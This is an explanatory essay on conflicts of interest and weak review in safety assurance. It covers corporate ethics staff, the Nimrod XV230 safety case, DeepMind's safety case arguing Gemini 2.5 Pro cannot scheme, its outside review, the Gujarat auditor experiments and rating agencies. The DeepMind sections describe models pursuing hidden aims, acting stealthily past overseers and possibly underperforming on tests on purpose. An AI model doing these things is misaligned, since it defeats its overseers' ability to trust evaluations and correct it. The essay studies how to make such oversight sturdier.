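*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people at large companies with offices in California, and on fieldwork at industry events. Most of the interviewees led teams and had some formal responsibility for ethics. Their employers had usually created these roles in response to outside criticism, but expected the people in them to use familiar business routines such as checklists, product reviews and estimates of legal or reputational risk. One interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a lot of it.

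Metcalf and colleagues warned that completing such a procedure can make people feel they have dealt with ethics even when the harm remains. They compared this with the normalisation of deviance at NASA, but noted that technology companies, unlike NASA, had no clear list of intolerable outcomes. Frontier AI companies' safety frameworks have since set some limits, but mostly for catastrophic harm.

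*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Colleagues were generally friendly to the ethics staff, but few ethics staff had the authority to change a product. They had to persuade product managers whose success depended on launch dates and measures such as revenue or user numbers. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

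Without a formal process for stopping a launch, people who objected took a personal risk. One interviewee said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". Another had started the AI ethics work at a company but left because he expected to find a serious problem one day and have to become a whistleblower, with "no protections in place for me". Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for women and people from minorities, and cited Gebru as an example.

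Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may miss some of the most tightly controlled staff, though people with a grievance may also have been keener to talk. One of its four authors worked at Google Research. According to Dean, Google reviews every paper its staff submit to outside publishers, so it presumably approved this study, which mentions Gebru's departure as a warning to others. This is slight evidence that Google's reviewers do not block all criticism.

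A more recent survey, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), found that 75 of 123 software practitioners (61%) who had noticed ethical issues in their software felt that their opinions on such issues were valued. That is better than the interviews might suggest. The survey covered software work generally, so it cannot show how safety staff at frontier AI companies feel.

The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people working in industry. Conditions have improved in some ways, with recent studies describing more formal policies, mandatory checks and dedicated staff than earlier ones. But more than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development, and staff still meet resistance from leaders when it would cost money or delay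 a launch. That count shows how often researchers hear the complaint and doesn't measure how many companies it applies to. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, which has an interest in the subject but also gives them direct knowledge of it.

Deng and colleagues also found that many staff win support by telling executives that responsible AI will protect the brand and keep customers' trust. This argument works well when protecting the brand means fixing a product, but it works against a researcher who wants to publish a finding about a product the company has no plans to change.

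## Safety cases: the Nimrod aircraft and DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims against its developers. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm in this way. OpenAI has since proposed safety cases as the eventual standard for frontier training runs. British engineers have written such documents for decades. In one, they declared the Nimrod, a military aircraft, safe shortly before a fire destroyed one of the planes.

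### How a safety case works

A safety case has three parts, which the computer scientist John Rushby sets out in *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010). The claim defines "safe" for a particular system in a particular setting. The evidence is a set of facts about the system and how engineers built it, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers can build a large case out of smaller ones, so a well-supported claim about the fuel system becomes evidence in the case for the whole aircraft.

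Suppose engineers claim that an aircraft will survive a fire in one of its compartments. Their evidence is a drawing showing a smoke detector and an extinguisher, and they argue that these would put out a fire in time. A critic could object that nobody fitted the extinguisher, that it works too slowly, or that the fire might start in the next compartment. Safety engineers call an objection that could overturn the conclusion a defeater.

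Britain has required safety cases from nuclear operators since 1965. It extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas in 1992, four years after an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, regulators could not update detailed rules as fast as technology changed, so the law increasingly left it to operators to show that they were controlling their own dangers.

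A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to operate the system, as the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme does. But the Navy tells its shipyards which records to produce, whereas whoever writes a safety case chooses the argument and evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people can always find some evidence that a system is safe. If that is their goal, they focus on the evidence that supports it and interpret the rest favourably, which psychologists call confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

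A persuasive safety case may be only weak evidence that a system is safe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 80% of systems are safe, and skilled authors can write a persuasive safety case for 95% of the safe ones and 90% of the dangerous ones. A reader who receives a persuasive case should then raise the probability that the system is safe from 80% to only about 81%. Now suppose a different team looks for dangers, and it reports a serious one in 60% of the dangerous systems and raises a false alarm about 10% of the safe ones. If this team reports nothing, the probability rises from 80% to 90%.

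Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that gives people much more confidence than its findings justify. They note that regulators typically assume that a procedure capable of demonstrating safety would also have revealed any danger. That assumption fails for the persuasive document in the example, because its authors could have written it whether the system was safe or dangerous.

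### A fire on an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and then caught fire on a pipe carrying very hot air in the lower fuselage. The valve that released the fuel and the pipe that ignited it had both worked as designed, so possibly nothing had broken.

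The manufacturers had created this danger in stages. They fitted the pipe in about 1969, added an air-conditioning system that kept it hot during flight in about 1979, and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. The safety case was the best chance to notice how these changes had combined. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had designed the aircraft, did the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, BAE's customer, did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

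The document contained several false statements about the part of the aircraft where the fire later started.

| Claim in the safety case | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The compartment had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The pipe was in use only when the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some ducting had none |
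| Fuel couplings leaked once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |

If the last claim referred to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required about 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night. If it referred to each coupling, the error was smaller, but the Military Aviation Authority still calls the figure far too optimistic. Mechanics could have corrected the figure, and aircrew could have said when the pipe was hot, but the authors did not involve them. Few people at the aircraft's home base knew that the safety case existed.

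Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who assumed this saw the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

The 30-year record was weaker evidence of safety than it sounded. The air force had already lost Nimrods to bird strikes and a stall, and had ditched another after a fire that the crew could not put out. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old when BAE handed over its work, and the air force had begun using the aircraft more intensively in the late 1990s. Most of that record therefore provided little evidence about the combination that destroyed XV230. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake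 up call".

### Who signed, and what they had read

BAE's reports left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the pipe had both labels. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had planned the work poorly, rushed it and cut corners. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved.

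The ministry's team, as the customer, could have found this out by reading the reports, but it had given the project to a relatively junior person without enough supervision and had not read them carefully. QinetiQ sent someone who was inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, and later signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon. The ministry's team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and classed the risk of fire from the pipe as "Tolerable".

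Three organisations had therefore taken part in the review, one of them specifically to be independent. Each could be reassured by the others' involvement. QinetiQ only had to open the reports to find enough information to object, so a stronger guarantee of its independence would have achieved little unless it also read them.

The ministry was under financial pressure throughout. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the organisation that supported the aircraft had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. A 1998 report on the Nimrod had warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. These pressures help explain why the customer was inattentive, but not why the contractor concealed the gaps. Haddon-Cave criticised ten people individually, including two former heads of the ministry's logistics organisation.

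BAE Systems (2009) said it deeply regretted the deaths and had already learnt from its mistakes. In another statement, quoted in *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, it said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". That may be true, because investigators had to cut short their work at the crash site when enemy forces were present, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. But it does not answer the criticism of BAE's reports, which would have been defective even if the aircraft had not crashed.

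### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were "invaluable" if people used them properly. He wanted the ministry to rename them "Risk Cases", so that their writers would ask how to manage a danger instead of assuming the aircraft was safe. They would be short, easy to understand and focused on the most serious hazards. The ministry would write them itself instead of paying a contractor, and the people who flew and repaired the aircraft would have a major role. He also wanted an independent regulator for military aviation, and added a "questioning culture" to the elements of safety culture that James Reason had listed.

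Haddon-Cave told the "Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference in 2013 that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. The Military Aviation Authority now regulates military aircraft, but its manual still uses the name "safety case" and still defines one as a "compelling" case that an aircraft is safe. According to the manual, too many safety cases are still collections of evidence with no coherent argument. The reforms did not fix that problem, though the old name may not have caused it.

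The manual does recommend that someone challenge the authors. It draws on Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who observed that organisations train people to assemble safety cases but often neglect the skills to criticise them. Kelly also warned of the "apologetic" safety case, which authors write after engineers have finished the design. By then a serious flaw would be very expensive to fix, so the authors look for reasons to accept it.

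### Leveson's case for trying to prove a system unsafe

Leveson rejects safety cases as a basis for regulation. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, she advised the presidential commission on the accident and heard many people propose them as the solution. In a 2014 mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argued that confirmation bias affects reviewers as well as authors, and that regulators cannot be experts in every kind of argument a company might invent. They would also need far more staff. Norway had about 100 people checking 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

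She added that nobody had shown safety cases to work better than detailed rules, and that some of the safest organisations, including SUBSAFE, did not use them. She thought some companies wanted safety cases because they hoped to escape strict procedures.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore regime as a regulator, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agreed that confirmation bias was a problem, but said this was why mature regimes rely on a strong regulator to challenge each case. He considered the Nimrod safety case a seriously flawed model and thought Leveson had given it too much weight. Rules suited American submarines because there were only a few designs, whereas almost every oil platform was different. He also cited a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify hazards, sometimes by making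 them examine their operations systematically for the first time.

Wilkinson is defending a system he helped build, but the Nimrod accident supports him on the main point. In her slides, Leveson blames the accident primarily on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave, however, also blamed design flaws, organisational failures and individuals, and concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. Nobody had seriously challenged the one BAE wrote. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who are also sympathetic to safety cases, accept that the worry about bias is credible but point out that critics could ask similar questions of any safety activity.

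Leveson suggests that reviewers try to show that a system is unsafe, which they can do without abandoning safety cases. Her slides describe analysts who did this for a new US missile defence system by searching for ways it could launch by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios every component worked as intended, as may have happened on XV230. This is Leveson's account of her own method, and one project cannot show how well it would work elsewhere. But even some supporters of safety cases want an adversarial reviewer. Rae (2013), in *Measurement + Control*, wrote that an outsider with such a mindset was the only real way to tell whether an organisation was managing safety well or merely thought it was.

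### What DeepMind claimed

DeepMind's safety case, by Mary Phuong and colleagues, avoids the hard question of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro has hidden aims. Instead it argues that the model could not cause severe harm even if it did. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a model with hidden aims would need both stealth, meaning the ability to act without its overseers noticing, and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
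2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both steps are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the first step with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests in which the model did poorly.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six specialists from a taskforce on AI governance, a London university and the nonprofit SaferAI.

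Each reviewer spent about one day a week on the review for three months. Together, this came to roughly four months of one person's time. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on their draft.

The reviewers followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy. Each first read the document alone and wrote down concerns. Together, they then listed the ways a model used inside a company could cause severe harm, to compare with DeepMind's list. Two members checked every step of the logic, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that DeepMind's evidence did not justify its conclusion. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped develop the method they used, Assurance 2.0, so the team's favourable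 opinion of it is not independent.

### The gaps the reviewers found

Barrett and colleagues praised the document as clear, thoughtful and unusually explicit about its weaknesses. But they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or written it only as research. It did not define "severe harm", so they set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. It covered "internal deployment" but did not specify whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, or whether "the model" included the tools and memory that staff might connect to it.

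The reviewers also disputed the first step of the argument. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found little support for this premise beyond a short analogy with human employees. They cited two accidents that caused severe harm without anyone needing to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

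The CrowdStrike example is strong evidence against the premise as DeepMind worded it. The Knight Capital example is weaker, because the loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Neither accident involved anyone pursuing a hidden aim, so they do not show that a scheming model could cause similar damage, but they do show that DeepMind needed better evidence that it could not.

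For the second step, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tests of these abilities, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The tests covered a limited range of tasks, and DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed. The conclusion might also soon be out of date, because situational awareness makes a product more useful and developers are working to increase it.

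### How far the state of the field explains the gaps

Barrett and colleagues attribute the gaps to the current state of the field, not to a failing unique to DeepMind. This is right for some of the gaps. AI safety practices are less mature than those in aviation or nuclear power, and the reviewers think tests of a model's behaviour alone cannot give enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision. DeepMind could not have solved that problem by writing a better document.

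The explanation does not excuse other gaps. DeepMind could have stated who would use the model, how much harm counted as severe, and whether executives had relied on the safety case. It had argued elsewhere that society, not DeepMind, should decide which harms are severe, but it could still have chosen a working definition, as the reviewers did.

However, the reviewers judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, which it may never have been meant to meet. A research paper can reasonably leave questions open, but the same omissions would be much more serious if DeepMind relied on this one to deploy the model.

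### A process for outside review

The reviewers recommend that a company first state which decision a safety case supports, and describe the system, its users and the hazards the company has considered. Reviewers should list the dangers themselves before they read the company's list, and work separately before they discuss their findings, so that one person's view does not influence the others. They should also ask the company which part of its argument it considers weakest. If BAE had been asked this, it would have had to mention the open hazards or lie.

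When a company must keep evidence confidential, Barrett and colleagues want it to disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, if possible, show it to trusted reviewers. The organisation, not individual employees, should take responsibility as the author, within a culture that does not punish people for raising problems. Reviewers should also check whether the people making the decision understand the risks, which the signatures at the Nimrod handover did not show.

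Time is a practical obstacle. Six people working full time could, in principle, have done four person-months of work in about three weeks, but that would cover only one round of criticism, with no time for the company to reply or the reviewers to check its answers. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level to judging its safeguards sufficient, so a review of this kind would have to start well before a company finished its model. Closer contact would have saved time, because the reviewers could have sent DeepMind's document back early and asked for the missing information instead of reconstructing it themselves.

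### Whether criticism discourages publication

Barrett and colleagues worried that publishing their criticism might make companies less willing to share safety cases. The risk is real because a detailed safety case gives critics much more to attack than a vague one. DeepMind defined its argument clearly enough for outsiders to find the weak steps, and they found many faults. They would have found far fewer if a company had published only a reassuring paragraph, even if its model was more dangerous.

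The reviewers tried to limit this effect by acknowledging what DeepMind had done well and supporting their criticisms with evidence. They could also have compared the document with what other companies had published on the same danger, so that readers could see which had published nothing. Reviewing safety cases only in private would spare companies embarrassment, but outsiders could not learn from the mistakes or check whether the company had corrected them. As a compromise, METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports with the company's cooperation and publishes its conclusions.

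Keeping the Nimrod's safety case out of sight made its errors harder to catch. The full document was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton, near Manchester. Any mechanic who had dealt with the leaks, or any crew member who knew that the pipe stayed hot in flight, could have found an error in it within minutes.

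## Experiments on reviewers paid by those they review

An accident inquiry can show that reviewers missed a danger, but it can rarely isolate the reason. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading BAE's reports, and nobody can rerun that review with a different adviser or contract. Researchers can come close to this in an experiment by changing who chooses and pays some reviewers, leaving the rest alone, and comparing both groups' reports with the truth. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) is the best study of this kind and describes a two-year experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

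### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered industrial plants that could pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited the plant three times, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But the plant still chose the auditor and paid the fee.

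This let plants choose lenient auditors. The average plant paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. Textile plants were by far the most common kind in the study, and a proper audit of one cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors must have skipped some measurements. Before the experiment began, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable.

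### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
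- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

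Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the plants' auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and true pollution in both groups.

| Share of readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to the colleges | About 56% | About 62% |
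| Particulates just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

The readings for particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, are the clearest sign that auditors made up numbers. Under the old rules, auditors reported almost three-quarters of these readings as falling in the top quarter of the permitted range, where few of the true values lay. A reading just under the limit attracts little attention, and inventing one costs less than taking a measurement.

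The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules. The improvement therefore doesn't just reflect better auditors moving to the reformed system.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that took part, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. That figure combines the two, and the fall in air pollution alone was small enough to be chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings nearly halves it,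 although those plants had bad records and the readings were probably genuine.

Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants less than 1.5 times over. The dirtiest plants therefore faced the harshest penalties from an honest report.

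### Which part of the package worked

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue, sensibly but without testing it, that the changes depended on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee without measuring anything, and an auditor who faced repeat visits but still needed the plant's business would have a reason to stay lenient.

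The timing provides some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy made their reports more accurate. When the bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. The researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat visits improved accuracy. Auditors whose work had recently been checked at a plant under the old rules reported more accurately at such plants afterwards.

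Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from a funder of the study, the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. By 2019 it had still not introduced the repeat visits, and officials would not say why. The state was therefore running an untested system. Software now picks the auditor, so a reputation for leniency wins less business, but a plant could still offer a bribe, and no college engineer would revisit the plant and expose a false report.

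### Auditors who believe their own figures

Most of the false reports in Gujarat were probably deliberate. An auditor who skips a measurement and writes down a convenient number can hardly believe the number is right, and audit firms that cheated at one plant were more honest at another. Reviewers can also mislead people without meaning to, as Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found in three experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*.

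In one experiment, 139 professional auditors considered five difficult accounting problems. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The effect is modest, but the auditors had reasons to guard against bias. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron.

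The other two experiments used members of the public, in groups of four. One person played the buyer of a fictional company and one the seller, and each had an adviser. All four read the same information. After reporting to their clients, the advisers gave the researchers a private valuation, and earned an extra $3 if it came close to a panel of professors' estimate, which was $14 million. The private valuations averaged $17.6 million among the sellers' advisers and $9.8 million among the buyers' advisers.

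Moore and colleagues had expected money to increase the bias. But private valuations did not differ detectably between advisers on a flat fee, advisers who shared their client's gains and advisers hoping for future work. In the last experiment every adviser had a flat fee, and the two sides' valuations still differed by $5.2 million. Getting to know the client made no clear difference either.

The advisers knew they were biased but badly underestimated how much. In the first of these two experiments, buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $130,000, but on average they were $4.2 million below the professors. In the second, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

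The experiment does not show that money is harmless. Each combination of role and pay had only about nine advisers, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. A $3 bonus is also a weak incentive, and nobody risked a lawsuit or a career. But the results suggest that a fixed salary is not enough to make a reviewer impartial. A safety researcher at an AI company may still judge the evidence as a member of the team, even with no bonus tied to the launch.

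### Moral seduction

An earlier paper, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), proposed a theory of how such a bias might grow into serious misconduct, a process it calls moral seduction. One year, an auditor lets a client use an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor says nothing because an objection would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it in time, and by the fourth both are hiding what they have done.

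At each stage the auditor can find an honest-sounding reason to continue. Confirmation bias makes this easier, and people are also more willing to approve someone else's biased figure than to propose one themselves. Objecting would bring an immediate, certain loss of income and goodwill, while staying silent only risks disgrace later, and people often gamble to avoid a certain loss.

The drift resembles what Diane Vaughan described at NASA, but it depends more on an individual reviewer's loyalty to a client. It is also less well supported. Each laboratory experiment took place in a single session, so the experiments are evidence of sincere bias but not of drift over several years. Enron fits the theory only in part, because at least some people at Arthur Andersen had noticed the problem. The firm's leaders overruled recommendations on the Enron account from its internal group for enforcing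 professional standards.

### Why it matters whether the bias is deliberate

A company that assumes its reviewers are lying will choose different remedies from one that assumes they are fooling themselves.

| Remedy | If reviewers know the report is wrong | If reviewers believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for false reports | Can deter them if someone is likely to catch them | Do little, because reviewers do not think the penalty applies to them |
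| Disclosing who pays | Warns readers, who may still trust the report too much | Has the same weakness, and may make reviewers feel freer to exaggerate |
| Having others repeat the work | Makes lying riskier | Reveals the error without anyone having to prove bad faith |
| Having someone else choose and pay | Removes much of the reason to lie | Removes one source of loyalty, though others can develop |

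Disclosure is popular because it is easy, but the 2006 paper cites research in which advisers sometimes gave more biased advice once their listeners knew about the conflict, perhaps because the advisers felt they had given fair warning. People also remain easy to influence when they know the advice is designed to manipulate them.

Investigators who look for proof of bad faith can also miss bias, because a reviewer who sincerely believes a biased judgement would not write an incriminating message about it. At hearings in 2000, American regulators wanted an email or memo showing that consulting work had corrupted an audit, and the accounting firms pointed out that none had turned up. Similarly, a lack of such messages at an AI company would show only that nobody had knowingly distorted a review.

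Moore and colleagues therefore proposed changing the relationship between auditors and their clients. Auditors would sell no other services to their clients, take no jobs with them, and serve a fixed term of perhaps five years, during which the client could not dismiss them. A board committee, rather than the managers under review, would choose the auditor, and a different firm would take over at the end of the term. They acknowledged that the evidence on compulsory rotation was mixed, since a new auditor understands the client less well.

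They also proposed that auditors make their own assessment instead of just approving the client's, but this proposal has weaker support. In the later experiment with professional auditors, requiring some of them to work out the right figure before they saw the company's made no detectable difference to the bias.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid for the ratings. Moody's began charging the borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this gap to measure how charging borrowers affected ratings. They compared both agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, so a general improvement in borrowers' finances could not explain a change at one agency alone.

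While only Moody's charged borrowers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save a borrower about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, where the borrower probably paid a higher fee or had more to gain from a better rating.

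This is strong evidence that payment affected ratings, although the change was not randomised. It does not prove that the new ratings were worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that agencies paid by borrowers became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults, perhaps because an agency working for the borrower may learn things an outsider would not. The ratings could have become both more generous and more informative, since an agency that rates every borrower too highly can still rank them correctly. Better ranking would help a safety review little, because the decision usually depends on whether a model is above or below a threshold, and a small upward bias could change the answer.

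Making investors pay may not remove the bias either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which raters favoured their investor clients' investments, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors who could spot a bad rating. Lucas (2023) argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that ending the incentive to inflate ratings will not by itself make them accurate. The jump in auditors' accuracy in Gujarat when the accuracy bonus began supports that view, because those auditors had already stopped depending on the plants for their fees.

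Separating teams within an organisation may help. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one rating agency, in which the team that monitored complex securities judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

### When a reputation for honesty pays

An auditor's reports are worthless to clients if everyone knows the auditor is dishonest, so concern for reputation should limit the bias. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found some support for this among the Gujarat plants that still chose their own auditors. Of the 17 audit firms it measured, 15 reported less pollution on average than the colleges found, but accuracy varied widely, and the best showed no significant bias.

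The more accurate firms seemed to earn more. A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy charged about 12% more for an audit than one at the 25th, and its clients were about 22% less likely to suffer a costly penalty from the regulator. The researchers suggest that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator they had nothing to hide. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 17 firms, and the difference in fees could be due to chance.

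If this explanation is right, reputation kept audits honest for the plants that needed them least. Dirty plants could still buy lenient reports, and audits across the market remained badly biased. Similarly, an AI company that invites a famously strict evaluator may be telling the public something true about its model, but this does not constrain a company that chooses a more lenient evaluator.

Reputation may work better where a few large firms dominate, because each has more to lose. Yet Arthur Andersen was one of the biggest names in accounting, and a partner whose career depends on one client may care more about that client than about the firm's name. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes continuing doubts about whether fear of regulators or of losing their reputation restrains rating agencies enough.

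### How far the results apply to AI

Random assignment requires a pool of reviewers to draw from. More than thirty audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat experiment, but few organisations can test a frontier AI model for catastrophic risks. OpenAI chose four to work inside the company. A random draw among four would still prevent a company from picking the most lenient, but each evaluator would expect to review the same company again soon, and so would have more reason to stay on good terms with it.

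Evaluators also need time to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets where learning about a client takes a lot of work. That would suit AI, although it would also give evaluators more time to become loyal to the company.

Paying AI evaluators from a central fund would solve less of the problem than it did for auditors in Gujarat, because evaluators depend on companies for access even when they take no fee, as was the case for METR and Redwood after the Hugging Face incident. The closest equivalent to the flat fee would be terms of access that a company sets before testing starts and cannot tighten after a bad result. Even then, where no law requires an audit, the company could refuse the same evaluator access next time.

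Repeat measurement is easier to copy. A second team could rerun a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model, without telling the original testers which ones. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the measurements never audited those plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work. But there are so few AI evaluators that the second team might be a rival of the original testers and later become their partner.

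The method also requires a quantity that two teams can measure in the same way. A model's score on a hacking test qualifies, but there is no standard way to measure whether its safeguards are sufficient. A bonus for accuracy would require such a measure too. Paying evaluators for each fault they found, instead of for accuracy, would encourage false alarms.

Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. More truthful AI evaluations would probably have the most effect where a bad result automatically delays a release, and the least where executives can launch despite it.

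## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviewers

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy required the company to pause or slow its work if a model crossed certain thresholds before the company had strong enough protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, thought this requirement had made honest review harder. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay defending the new version, he wrote that the company's risk assessment had felt "subject to distortive pressures".

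### How a strict rule makes bad news expensive

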